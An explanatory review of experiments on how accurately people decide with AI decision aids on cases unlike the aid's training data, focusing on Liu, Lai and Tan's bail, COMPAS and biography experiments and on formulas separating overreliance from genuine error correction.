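# How accurate are people working with an AI aid on cases unlike its training data? The experimental evidence

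## What counts as an out-of-distribution case, and what a team is compared with

An AI decision aid is a computer program that shows a person a prediction about a case before the person makes a decision. Judges use such aids in bail hearings, doctors in diagnosis and lenders in judging credit risk. Researchers usually measure how well a person and an aid do together on cases that resemble the aid's training data. In daily use, people also face cases unlike that data, and in a small number of experiments researchers have now scored people working with aids on both kinds of case separately.

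### Familiar and shifted cases

Developers might build an aid for bail decisions from the records of several thousand past defendants, all aged 25 or over, whom a court released before trial. Each record lists a few attributes, such as age, prior arrests and type of offence, and whether the defendant kept to the terms of release or broke them by missing a court date or getting arrested again. These records are the *training data*. A learning algorithm uses them to find a rule that links the attributes to the outcome, and the aid applies that rule to every new defendant. If a judge uses the aid for a 19-year-old, it returns a prediction just as it would for a 40-year-old, even though the training data included no teenagers.

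A new 40-year-old defendant from the same courts is an *in-distribution case*, meaning one from the same population as the training data. "Distribution" here means which sorts of case occur and how often. The 19-year-old is an *out-of-distribution case*, or shifted case, meaning one from a population, range or category that the training data did not cover. The cutoff at 25 comes from an experiment in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021).

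Why might the rule fail for the 19-year-old? Suppose that the risk of breaking the terms falls steeply between 18 and 25 and hardly changes after that. An algorithm that has only records of people over 25 will find that age barely matters. Extended to a teenager, the rule then puts the risk too low. Nothing about teenagers has changed in the meantime; the records just never included any. This is *covariate shift*, a change in which inputs occur while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. In the notation of lecture slides by MIT's David Sontag, with x for the attributes and y for the outcome:

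P_old(x) ≠ P_new(x), but P_old(y | x) = P_new(y | x)

A change is no longer covariate shift if the relationship between attributes and outcomes changes too. If courts began texting reminders to defendants, for example, a person with the same attributes would be more likely to appear than the old records suggest, and the rule would be out of date even for 40-year-olds.

Shifts outside the laboratory often mix the two. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk assessment in criminal justice, gives the examples of models built mostly on male inmates and then applied to women, and a prison-release algorithm that officials used for probation. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool used in the United States, is based on 1.5 million cases from across the country, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), and the defendants in any one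 county may differ from that national pool. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* reports that models predicting how patients with schizophrenia respond to antipsychotic medication were highly accurate within the clinical trial that supplied their data but no better than chance on other trials.

A familiar case can still be hard to predict. A 40-year-old with a long but old record may be one, even though the training data include hundreds of people like him. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a model's loss of performance on a new population into parts, which distinguishes an increase in hard but frequently seen cases from poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training. The distinction matters for experiments with people because a hard case may also be hard for the person, while a case that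 is only missing from the data need not be.

Different kinds of shift can also affect performance differently. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on several out-of-distribution datasets and measured whether performance on one correlated with performance on another, after controlling for performance on familiar data. They found no overall trend. The correlation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, depending on the model. A result about 19-year-old defendants therefore may not hold for out-of-distribution cases in general.

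### Why a random split flatters the AI

Researchers usually test a model by shuffling one dataset, fitting the model to most of the records and scoring it on the rest. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training records. But the shuffle also spreads every age group, courthouse and year over both parts in roughly equal proportions, so every test case is in-distribution. The test part will include teenagers, for example, only if the training part does too.

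A little bookkeeping shows what the test leaves out. Call the training population P and the population in actual use Q, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does. Then

error on Q = error on the training records + (error on P − error on the training records) + (error on Q − error on P)

A random split estimates the sum of the first two terms, which is the error on P. It can't measure the last term, the extra error caused by the shift, because its test cases come from P.

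The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a hip fracture model whose predictions depended on which X-ray scanner and which technician had produced the image. Randomly splitting one hospital's scans into training and test sets puts images from the same scanners in both, so the model can still use this shortcut on the test set, where its success is mistaken for skill at detecting fractures. The shortcut stops working at a hospital with different scanners.

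A random split is still reasonable when the aid will be used on the same population its training data came from, but researchers often want to make broader claims. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of how researchers test models, cites work showing that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent deployment poorly. Alternatives such as holding out events or regions are well understood, but researchers often treat them as secondary. In *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) reviewed 137 studies that apply machine learning to floods, wildfires and other hazards. Ninety-eight reported some out-of-distribution experiment, but only 31 based their main result on events held out from training, and only 25 on held-out regions.

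In an experiment with people, a random split also gives the AI an advantage, because the test cases match its training data and the people did not learn from that dataset. Liu and colleagues took this advantage as their starting point. They call the design a best-case scenario for the AI, one that leaves people little room to contribute.

### Three baselines

In these experiments, a *human-AI team* is a person who makes the final decision with an AI's advice available. The team's accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with.

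One baseline is the accuracy of unaided people on the same kind of case. Team accuracy minus this figure is the *gain over the person*, which helps show whether giving staff the aid was worthwhile. Another baseline is the AI's accuracy alone on the same cases. Team accuracy minus that figure is the *gain over the AI*, which shows whether the person's involvement made the decisions more or less accurate. A negative gain over the AI is not by itself a reason to remove the person. Liu and colleagues point out that there are legal and ethical reasons for people to make the final decision in matters like bail, regardless of accuracy.

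The most demanding baseline is the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate. A team that beats it has achieved *complementary performance*. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) illustrates this with an imaginary doctor and algorithm, scored by average loss, where lower is better. The doctor's loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.5. If the doctor's loss with the algorithm is between those two figures, the algorithm has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have done better on this measure with the algorithm alone. If it is 0.45, the performance is complementary.

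The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict on shifted cases. Take some invented figures, in per cent of decisions correct:

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 70 | 62 |
| Team | 66 | 61 |
| Gain over the person | +6 | +1 |
| Gain over the AI | −4 | −1 |

The same decisions lead to different conclusions depending on whether the team is compared with the person or the AI. Most of the team's advantage over the person disappears out of distribution, but the team does better relative to the AI there than it does in distribution. Its performance is not complementary on either kind of case, meaning that it does not beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

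### Following and overriding advice

Where the team's accuracy comes from depends on how people treat the advice. To *override* it is to make a final decision that differs from advice one has seen. Crossing this with whether the advice was right gives four possibilities:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Appropriate agreement | Overreliance |
| **Person overrides it** | Underreliance | Appropriate disagreement |

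*Overreliance* is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is overriding it when it is right. Liu and colleagues, who devised this scheme, call these overtrust and undertrust, but they measure behaviour, not trust. A judge who agrees with the aid may have trusted it or may have reached the same view independently.

For a yes-or-no decision the table leads straight to the gain over the AI. The team is right when the person follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. The AI alone is right whenever the advice is right, whatever the person does with it. Subtract one from the other and the cases of appropriate agreement cancel, which leaves

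gain over the AI = share of cases with wrong advice overridden − share of cases with right advice overridden

It is the number of errors people correct minus the number they introduce. The invented in-distribution figures above would arise if, in 100 cases, people overrode 5 of the 30 wrong predictions and 9 of the 70 right ones, for a net loss of 4 correct answers.

To improve on a good aid, a person has to be quite selective about when to override it. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, there are 70 chances to spoil a decision for every 30 chances to rescue one, so people must override wrong advice at more than 2.3 times the rate at which they override right advice to be more accurate than the aid. At 62% accuracy, the required ratio is about 1.6. A less accurate aid is therefore easier to improve on, even if people's judgement has not improved.

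The calculation is more complicated when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can override wrong advice and still get the case wrong. When the answer is a number, such as the price of a flat, people usually adjust the AI's prediction rather than accept or reject it outright, and researchers measure by how much.

### The hope and the worry

In experiments that split the data randomly into training and test cases, teams seldom beat the more accurate of the person and the AI working alone. Liu and colleagues hypothesized that people might help more on cases unlike the training data, because they would be better able to spot mistaken patterns in the AI's predictions. A judge, for example, can still understand 19-year-olds when the aid's dataset leaves them out, because the judge's understanding does not come from that dataset.

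The question of when a person should overrule a model is much older than machine learning. In the 1940s psychologists were arguing over whether to forecast a person's behaviour by statistical formula or by clinical judgement. Gordon Allport favoured judgement. He denied that a figure for a whole class of delinquents, say that 80% of those from broken homes reoffend, settles anything about a particular individual. Paul Meehl largely favoured the formula, but he took seriously the question of when to depart from it, in *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?* (Meehl, 1958). The standard example is the broken leg. A model predicts very well whether people will go to the cinema in a given week, but one of them turns out to have a broken thigh bone and a cast the length of the leg. Anybody who knows this should ignore the model's prediction for that person. Meehl's answer was to overrule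 the formula when the situation is as plain as a broken leg, and otherwise very rarely.

The broken leg and the 19-year-old are somewhat different problems, though they often occur together. With the broken leg, the person knows about the cast and the model doesn't. Participants in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) were in a similar position, because they saw eight facts about each apartment alongside a price prediction from a model that used only two of them. With the 19-year-old, the judge and the aid both have the defendant's age, and the judge's only advantage is a better idea of what it means. An experiment can therefore give people one of these advantages without the other. If people fail to catch errors when they see the same few attributes as the aid, that is little evidence of how a doctor who has also talked to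 the patient would do.

Modern statements of the hope are mostly based on the extra facts that people have and algorithms lack. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) uses the example of emergency-room triage, where people often have richer information even though algorithms often outperform them. *Promises and pitfalls* notes that tools for predicting reoffending have no access to a defendant's intentions. The hope also appears in practical guidance. The supplement on clinicians and dataset shift advises hospitals to set up a process for frontline staff to flag a suspected shift for formal review, which works only if the staff notice the shift.

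The opposing worry is that people will keep following the aid's advice on cases where it has become less reliable. They form their view of an aid on the cases they have seen it handle, most of them familiar ones on which it was usually right. When the 19-year-old's file comes up, the prediction appears in the same place and format as all the others, and people may trust it as much as they did the earlier ones. Published accuracy figures may not help, since they tend to come from familiar data too. He, Bharos and Gadiraju note in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that feedback about performance on one dataset is an unreliable guide because models perform differently out of distribution.

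The hypothesis in *Warnings and Endorsements*, a study of numerical predictions, is that people adjust an AI's predictions by too similar an amount on familiar and unfamiliar cases, when they should adjust more on unfamiliar ones. They could then change the prediction too little for the teenager, an unfamiliar case, and too much for the 40-year-old, a familiar one. For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding test is whether people override wrong advice more often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, without also rejecting more of the right advice.

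## How to build an experiment that separates familiar cases from shifted ones

To compare people's behaviour on familiar and unfamiliar cases, researchers need to know which cases are unfamiliar to the aid, but datasets do not come with that label. Researchers usually withhold part of a dataset from the model, then show participants cases from both parts. Liu and colleagues did this with three datasets. Their experiment is a good worked example because they report their choices in detail, including some that weaken their results.

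### Where to cut the data

Two of the datasets are about defendants. ICPSR, the source of the cutoff at age 25 in the bail example, comes from the US Department of Justice and gives seven attributes for each of 40,551 people arrested between 1990 and 2009. The task is to predict whether a released defendant will break the terms of release. COMPAS, which became well known through a ProPublica article on machine bias, covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. BIOS has 205,360 short biographies from the web. Participants read a biography and choose the person's profession from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor, which a classifier tended to mix up.

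Liu and colleagues cut each dataset on a single attribute, which they chose by three criteria. The cut should make sense to people, which rules out sorting biographies by their number of punctuation marks. The AI's accuracy should differ between the two sides. The attribute should also be spread fairly smoothly over its range, so that there are several places to cut. Gender was unsuitable because the AI's accuracy on the two sides differed by only 1 percentage point in ICPSR and 3 in BIOS. Prior convictions were unsuitable because so many defendants have none that they would fill the two lowest tenths of the data, and a cut between those tenths would not distinguish the people on either side. They chose age for the two recidivism datasets and length in characters for BIOS.

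They then sorted the cases by that attribute into ten bins of equal size and tried different sets of bins as training data. For ICPSR they compared training on the five youngest bins, on people aged 25 to 36, and on everybody aged 25 or over. The last option gave the largest gap in accuracy between familiar and excluded cases, so they used it. The cutoff is age 26 in COMPAS and 281 characters in BIOS, where the shorter biographies are the shifted cases.

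The aid is a linear support vector machine, which gives each attribute value or word a weight and predicts from the sum. The researchers fitted it on 70% of the cases in the in-distribution bins and tuned it on another 10%. The remaining 20% supplied the familiar test cases, and the excluded bins supplied the shifted ones. They balanced the outcomes in the test data so that random guessing would score 50% on the recidivism tasks. They then drew 180 cases of each kind at random, and every participant judged 10 of each kind.

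### Who sees the advice, and when

Liu and colleagues recruited participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They assigned 216 people to each of six conditions, or 1,296 for each task, and nobody took part twice. Participants practised on a few examples before making their 20 decisions. Static help shows the AI's prediction and highlights the attributes or words behind it. Interactive help also lets people change the input and see how the prediction changes.

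| Condition | Help during practice | Help during the 20 decisions | AI advice visible at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None/None | None | None | No |
| Static/None | Static | None | No |
| Interactive/None | Interactive | None | No |
| Static/Static | Static | Static | Yes |
| Interactive/Static | Interactive | Static | Yes |
| Interactive/Interactive | Interactive | Interactive | Yes |

Only the three conditions with visible advice can show whether people override the aid. The paper reports rates of agreement with the AI for all six conditions, but people in None/None never saw any advice. Their results provide the unaided baseline on both kinds of case. No condition shows a prediction without an explanation, so the design cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation.

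People who agree with an AI's advice may have reached the same answer without it, so many researchers ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, accept that this method makes the influence of the advice easier to isolate. But they consider it artificial, because aids at work usually show their advice immediately, and they point out that thinking a problem through first can itself reduce overreliance.

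### Other ways to create a shift

An age cutoff leaves part of an attribute's range out of the training data. It tests whether people can correct for a rule that the model has extended too far. It suits attributes such as age, where people have some knowledge of the excluded group, here teenagers, from outside the experiment. *Warnings and Endorsements*, which studies outliers, also belongs in this category. The length cutoff in BIOS is a milder shift than the age cutoff, because the model treats a biography as a collection of separate words, and a short biography contains much the same words as a long one, only fewer.

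A shifted case can also combine ordinary values in an unusual way, as some apartments did in the price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Many apartments have one bedroom and some have three bathrooms, but few have both. Cases like this test whether people consider the attributes together. A warning system that checked each value against its own range would miss them.

A harsher test uses a category that the model never learned. An image classifier with sixteen categories assigns every picture to one of them, so its advice on a picture of a giraffe must be wrong if it has no giraffe category. Researchers can use such pictures to test whether people notice bad advice, but to test whether people reject only bad advice, they also need pictures on which the advice is right. Otherwise, a participant who overrode everything would appear to have perfect judgement.

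Whether degraded images count as shifted cases depends on how the researchers trained the model. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues asked 132 people to sort 256 photographs into sixteen categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The photographs had eight levels of visual noise, from none to severe. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, which the researchers had trained to be less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. People had the classifier's advice on 192 of the images and none on the other 64, and they learned the right answer after every image. Advice from all three classifiers made people more accurate, even when the classifier was less accurate than they were. With advice, people came close to a theoretical ceiling, which counts an image as correct whenever either the person or the classifier gets it right.

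The researchers had trained all three classifiers on every level of noise, so a very noisy image was a hard in-distribution case, and the experiment does not show how well people cope when an aid meets unfamiliar cases. It supports the narrower conclusion that people can use advice well on hard cases when they are good at the task themselves and get constant feedback. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues give both as likely reasons for the result, and they note that immediate feedback is not always possible outside the laboratory. Researchers could turn the design into a test of shift by training the classifiers on clean images only. The rest of the design is worth keeping because all participants classified the same 256 images, some with advice on a given image and some without, which lets researchers compare aided and unaided accuracy image by image.

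The most realistic method is to take the shifted cases from another site. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, trained a model to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia and then applied it to Reddit. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that are flagged, fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6. The 240 participants wrote rules for when to act on the model's predictions, for example only if a comment contains a particular insult, rather than judging comments one at a time. They were given no figures on the model's performance. On Wikipedia, the model with these rules beat both the model alone and plain keyword rules that used no AI. On Reddit, it beat the model alone but not the plain keyword rules.

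Changing the site alters several things at once, which makes such results harder to interpret. Communities differ in what they tolerate, so the same comment may count as toxic on one site but not on the other, which is no longer covariate shift. The new site may also be easier for people. Lai and colleagues found that on Reddit, a person could outperform the model just by reporting every comment that contained either of two slurs.

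### When the researchers pick the drop

Liu and colleagues chose their ICPSR cut because it produced a large drop in the AI's accuracy. To draw the 180 cases of each kind, they also tried five random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random selection, and kept the one that gave the largest drop. In that sample, the AI's accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on shifted cases in the recidivism tasks and about 7 points lower in BIOS.

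Choosing the cut this way is defensible because the researchers wanted a contrast large enough for people to react to, but the result then applies to a bad shift, not a typical one. The choice of seed is harder to defend because it favors samples in which chance enlarged the drop. With 180 cases of each kind and accuracies between 55% and 70%, the measured drop varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The largest of five such drops will on average exceed the true one by a little more than one standard deviation, or about 6 points. Consistent with this estimate, the paper's appendix shows that the familiar cases in the final ICPSR sample were easier for the AI than those in the full test set.

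This selection makes the AI look better on familiar cases and worse on shifted ones, so the team's gain over the AI will seem larger on shifted cases even if people treat its advice the same way in both. The rates at which people override right and wrong advice are safer measures, because a lucky seed changes how many predictions are right but not how people respond to a right or wrong one.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) notes that raw accuracy depends on the share of cases the AI gets right. Across three tasks, teams were between 6.3 and 24.7 points more accurate than people alone where the AI was right. On all 23 items where the AI was wrong, teams were less accurate than people alone. An experimenter can therefore raise or lower the team's overall gain over people alone by changing the share of items the AI gets right.

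### Shifted or just difficult?

In the recidivism tasks, the shifted cases were also harder for people. Unaided participants were right on 60.9% of familiar ICPSR cases and 55.9% of shifted ones, and on 60.0% and 54.5% in COMPAS. In BIOS the shifted cases were easier, with participants right on 63.5% of familiar biographies and 68.4% of the short ones. Liu and colleagues call the extra difficulty in the recidivism tasks a side effect of their split. It means that if people treat advice about young defendants differently, they may have noticed that the aid is less reliable there, or they may just be less sure of their own answers.

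The unaided group shows how much harder the cases are for people. To find out how much harder they are for an AI, researchers can train a second model on the shifted population and test it there. Call the original model O and the second model Y, for older and younger defendants. Then

O's accuracy on older − O's accuracy on younger = (O's accuracy on older − Y's accuracy on younger) + (Y's accuracy on younger − O's accuracy on younger)

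Suppose model O, trained on older defendants, is right on 67% of older defendants and 57% of younger ones. Model Y, trained on younger defendants, can show how much of that 10-point drop comes from the shift. The gap between O's accuracy on older defendants and Y's on younger ones measures the difference in difficulty, since each model is predicting for the group it trained on. The gap between Y and O on younger defendants measures the effect of the shift. If Y is right on 60% of younger defendants, 7 of the 10 points come from difficulty and 3 from the shift. If Y is right on 66%, the shift accounts for 9 points. For a fair comparison, both models need similar amounts of training data.

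*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tests formulas that combine human and AI predictions. It holds out one topic at a time and compares a formula fitted on the other topics with one fitted on the held-out topic. For one group of price questions in ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, the formula fitted on the other topics had the lower error, perhaps because it was fitted on more data. Performance therefore does not always suffer on a held-out category.

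### Borderline cases

A single cutoff puts a 24-year-old in the same group as an 18-year-old, although the 24-year-old is probably much more like the 25-year-olds in the training data. Averaging over the shifted group hides any difference between the two and cannot show how far a case must be from the training data before people treat the advice differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real shifts can be continuous and hard to quantify, but defend the clean separation as a reasonable first attempt because cases very close to the training data may not be interesting to study.

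Reporting results by distance from the cutoff would be an improvement, but it requires more cases. Spread over the ages 18 to 24, 180 shifted defendants come to only about 26 for each year of age. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can set the size of the shift directly. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) does this with a single parameter.

### What participants know about the aid

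The COMPAS instructions in Liu and colleagues' experiment told participants that they would review six profiles, predict 20 more and answer a survey, but not that the AI had learned only from defendants aged 26 or over. Participants therefore had no direct reason to trust a prediction less for a 20-year-old than for a 40-year-old. In *You’d Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), by contrast, people knew about the shift. An experiment can test whether uninformed participants notice a shift unprompted or whether informed participants make good use of knowing about it.

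Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experiment can show bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants must know which answers are possible, how the researchers will score each one, and enough about how predictions relate to outcomes to judge how likely each outcome is. If a perfectly rational person with the same information could not have identified the best decision, the researchers have no standard by which to call anyone's decision biased. A bad outcome is not enough to show bias either, since someone who takes an umbrella because rain is forecast has not made a mistake if it stays dry.

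Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions from a survey of work published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which led to conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. In only 10 of the 39 did participants get enough information to support such a conclusion, seven in every condition and three in some. Another four were reported in too little detail to judge. The apartment-price experiment met the standard in some of its conditions. Liu and colleagues' experiment was not in the sample.

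Hullman and colleagues often found that researchers had told participants how accurate the model was on held-out data, then shown them cases on which its accuracy was different. This fault matters especially for shifted cases, because an experiment that mixes them with familiar ones will have it whenever it quotes a single accuracy figure from familiar data.

Relying on an aid for shifted cases can be reasonable when a person cannot tell which cases are shifted. Suppose familiar and shifted cases are equally common, and an aid is right on 70% of the familiar ones and 55% of the shifted ones, while a person alone is right on 60% of both. If the person cannot tell the two kinds apart, always following the aid is better than working alone, because the aid is right on 62.5% of cases overall. The person will then follow all of its wrong advice, which is complete overreliance by the usual measure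 but not an error of reasoning. Following the aid on shifted cases would be an error if the person knew which cases were shifted and how much less accurate the aid was on them.

Experiments can still be useful when participants don't know what the aid was trained on. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that an aid caused people to decide more or less accurately. Researchers can also report that people followed wrong advice as often on shifted cases as on familiar ones, and how many wrong decisions this caused. A hospital may need this information because its own staff may also not know what the aid was trained on. But researchers can't conclude from these results that people were irrational.

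Giving participants all the relevant information is difficult in these experiments, because researchers hope participants will contribute knowledge of their own. Hullman and colleagues suggest collecting each person's own prediction before showing the advice, then treating the decision as a choice between the two predictions. Researchers can calculate the best score anyone could expect from that choice and compare participants' scores with it instead of with 100%.

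### A checklist for published designs

- What did the model train on? A noisy image or an unusual defendant is out-of-distribution only if the training data lacked such cases.
- Did the researchers choose the cut or the sample by looking at the AI's accuracy? If so, the drop is probably larger than a typical one.
- Did unaided people judge both kinds of case, and how much harder were the shifted ones for them?
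- How well does a model do on the shifted cases if they are part of its training data?
- Could participants see the advice when they decided, and had they already given an answer of their own?
- Does the paper separate cases with right advice from cases with wrong advice?
- Are there results for cases just outside the training data as well as far from it?
- What did participants know about the training data, the aid's accuracy on each kind of case and the scoring? If they knew little, the paper can describe their reliance but not call it a bias.

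## How to measure the team's gain or loss on shifted cases

On shifted cases, a team can become less accurate and still improve relative to the AI if the AI's accuracy falls more. Some of that relative improvement would appear even if people treated the advice exactly as before. An experimenter has to calculate how much before judging whether people noticed the shift.

### The accounting

Four quantities fix a team's accuracy on any set of cases:

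- *a*, the AI's accuracy
- *c*, the share of right advice that people follow
- *w*, the share of wrong advice that people follow
- *r*, the share of overrides of wrong advice that land on the right answer

A team can get a case right in two ways. People follow right advice, which happens on a share *ac* of all cases, or they override wrong advice and choose the right answer instead, which happens on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*r*. Adding the two gives the team's accuracy, and subtracting *a* from the sum gives

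gain over the AI = (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*r* − *a*(1 − *c*)

In a two-way choice, *r* is 1, and the formula is the usual count of errors corrected minus errors introduced. With the five professions in BIOS, *r* is lower because a participant may rightly reject "physician" for a teacher's biography and then choose "surgeon". Someone who picked at random among the other four professions would be right a quarter of the time.

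The gain over the AI is positive when

(1 − *w*)*r* / (1 − *c*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The left side, which depends on the people, is the ratio of the two override rates, now adjusted for *r*. The right side depends only on the AI.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the same accounting for choices between two options and derive a limit on how many predictions a person can override before the team must do worse than the AI. An AI that is right 90% of the time makes 10 errors in 100 cases. A person who overrides more than 20 of its predictions must reverse more than 10 correct ones, so the team will do worse than the AI however good the person is at spotting mistakes. With an AI that is right 55% of the time, a person could override almost 90 predictions and the team could still, in principle, do better than the AI.

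### The same behaviour on both kinds of case

Suppose people follow 80% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice on both familiar and shifted cases. These two rates are invented for illustration. The accuracies of the AI and of unaided people come from Liu and colleagues' measurements on ICPSR, the bail dataset with the cutoff at age 25.

| Per cent correct | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
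|---|---|---|
| AI alone (measured) | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| Unaided people (measured) | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Team (calculated, *c* = 0.8, *w* = 0.7) | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| Gain over the AI | −4.2 | +2.5 |
| Gain over the person | +3.3 | +1.6 |

The in-distribution team accuracy, for example, is 0.684 × 0.8 + 0.316 × 0.3 = 0.642, which is below the AI's own 0.684. On the shifted cases the team beats the AI, although people behave the same way. On both kinds of case, they correct wrong advice at 1.5 times the rate at which they reject right advice. The team beats the AI only when this ratio exceeds the AI's ratio of right to wrong predictions, which is 2.2 in distribution and 1.2 on the shifted cases. On the shifted cases the team also achieves complementary performance.

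More generally, if the AI's accuracy falls by *d* points and people go on following advice at the same rates, the gain over the AI rises by

*d* × [1 − *c* + (1 − *w*)*r*]

The bracket is 0.5 in the example, so a drop of 13.4 points in the AI's accuracy adds 6.7 points to the gain. The bracket is never negative, and it is zero only if people follow all the right advice and correct none of the wrong advice. With almost any other behaviour, a team that trails the AI on familiar cases will catch up somewhat on shifted ones. For example, a participant who overrides every fifth prediction without reading the file will trail the AI by 7.4 points on the familiar ICPSR cases and by 2.0 points on the shifted ones. A narrower gap to the AI is therefore not evidence that people noticed anything.

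Liu and colleagues' choice of random seed may have exaggerated the drop in the AI's accuracy by about 6 points. By the same formula, at the invented rates, that alone would raise the team's gain over the AI on shifted cases by about 3 points relative to its gain on familiar ones.

The team's gain over unaided people shrinks if the team's accuracy falls by more than theirs. In the example, the team loses 6.7 points and unaided people lose 5.0, so the gain shrinks by 1.7 points. If unaided people had found the young defendants harder to judge and lost 10 points instead, the gain would have grown.

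### The measured gap to the AI

Liu and colleagues report the accuracy of unaided people and of the AI on all three tasks. The table's last column adds the break-even ratio, *a* / (1 − *a*).

| Task | Cases | Unaided people (%) | AI alone (%) | People minus AI | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Familiar | 60.9 | 68.4 | −7.5 | 2.2 |
| ICPSR | Shifted | 55.9 | 55.0 | +0.9 | 1.2 |
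| COMPAS | Familiar | 60.0 | 65.5 | −5.5 | 1.9 |
| COMPAS | Shifted | 54.5 | 56.1 | −1.6 | 1.3 |
| BIOS | Familiar | 63.5 | 84.1 | −20.6 | 5.3 |
| BIOS | Shifted | 68.4 | 76.6 | −8.2 | 3.3 |

The AI figures cover the cases that unaided participants drew, and they differ by up to 1.2 points from the AI's accuracy on the full samples of 180. Since some draws are easier for the AI than others, Liu and colleagues compare participants with the AI on the same cases. This is good practice, and it makes the measured gain over the AI fairly precise, because cases where the person and the AI give the same answer add nothing to the difference in accuracy.

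On familiar cases, participants were significantly less accurate than the AI in every task and every condition. On shifted cases, they were never significantly more accurate than the AI. In BIOS they were still significantly less accurate in every condition, which is not surprising given the break-even ratio of 3.3. If participants chose another wrong profession in a third of the cases where they overrode wrong advice, they would have had to override wrong advice almost five times as often as right advice to match the AI.

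The gap to the AI was nevertheless significantly smaller on shifted cases in at least 16 of the 18 combinations of task and condition. One exception was the ICPSR group that had static help during practice only. The unaided COMPAS group may be another, because the main text reports a significant difference but a figure caption in the appendix reports none.

Liu and colleagues use "human-AI team" for participants in all six conditions, including the three without visible advice. But the unaided group's gap to the AI also changed on shifted cases, from −7.5 points to +0.9 in ICPSR and from −20.6 to −8.2 in BIOS. Teamwork cannot explain this change, because the group worked without the AI. The gain over the AI was above zero, though never significantly, in five combinations of recidivism task and condition. In three of those five, participants saw no advice while deciding. The highest gain in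 ICPSR came from people who had practised with interactive explanations and then decided alone.

For participants who saw advice, Schoeffer and colleagues used the published ICPSR results on familiar cases to infer how many times people overrode right and wrong advice. Their figures imply that people given static explanations followed about 85% of right advice and 87% of wrong advice, so they were slightly worse than random at choosing what to override. If people had kept to those rates on shifted cases, their gain over the AI would have risen from about −6 points on familiar cases to −2.5 on shifted ones. Liu and colleagues measured a gain slightly above zero on the shifted cases, so roughly half of the improvement would have occurred without any change in override rates. The other half is only a few points, but it suggests that these participants treated the advice differently on shifted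 cases. Comparing override rates on the two kinds of cases would test this directly.

On the shifted ICPSR cases, the accuracy of people and the AI was within a point, but no condition produced a significant gain over the AI. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had suggested that teams do best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Liu and colleagues conclude from their result that similar accuracy may not be enough for complementary performance.

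### The measured gain over unaided people

In the two recidivism tasks, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between any two conditions, on familiar or shifted cases. Advice barely changed accuracy on familiar ICPSR cases, so there was little gain to lose on shifted ones. On the familiar cases, people were right 60.9% of the time unaided, 61.5% with advice and static explanations, and 60.7% with advice and interactive explanations.

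In BIOS, the advice did help. On familiar biographies, all three groups that saw advice were significantly more accurate than all three groups that did not. The same was true on the short, shifted biographies, except that the group that practised with interactive explanations and then had static ones was not significantly more accurate than the unaided group. Unaided participants were also significantly more accurate on short biographies than on long ones, while participants with advice were not. This suggests that advice improved accuracy less on shifted cases, but it does not establish that, because a change can be significant in one group and not in another even when both groups changed by similar amounts. Liu and colleagues do not report a test of whether the gain from advice changed.

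An experiment of this size would probably miss a change as small as the one in the illustration, where the gain over the person shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 1.6. Each condition produced 2,160 decisions on each kind of case. If those decisions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points for a difference in accuracy between two groups, and about 4 points for the change in that difference between familiar and shifted cases. The null results in the recidivism tasks are therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm from the aid.

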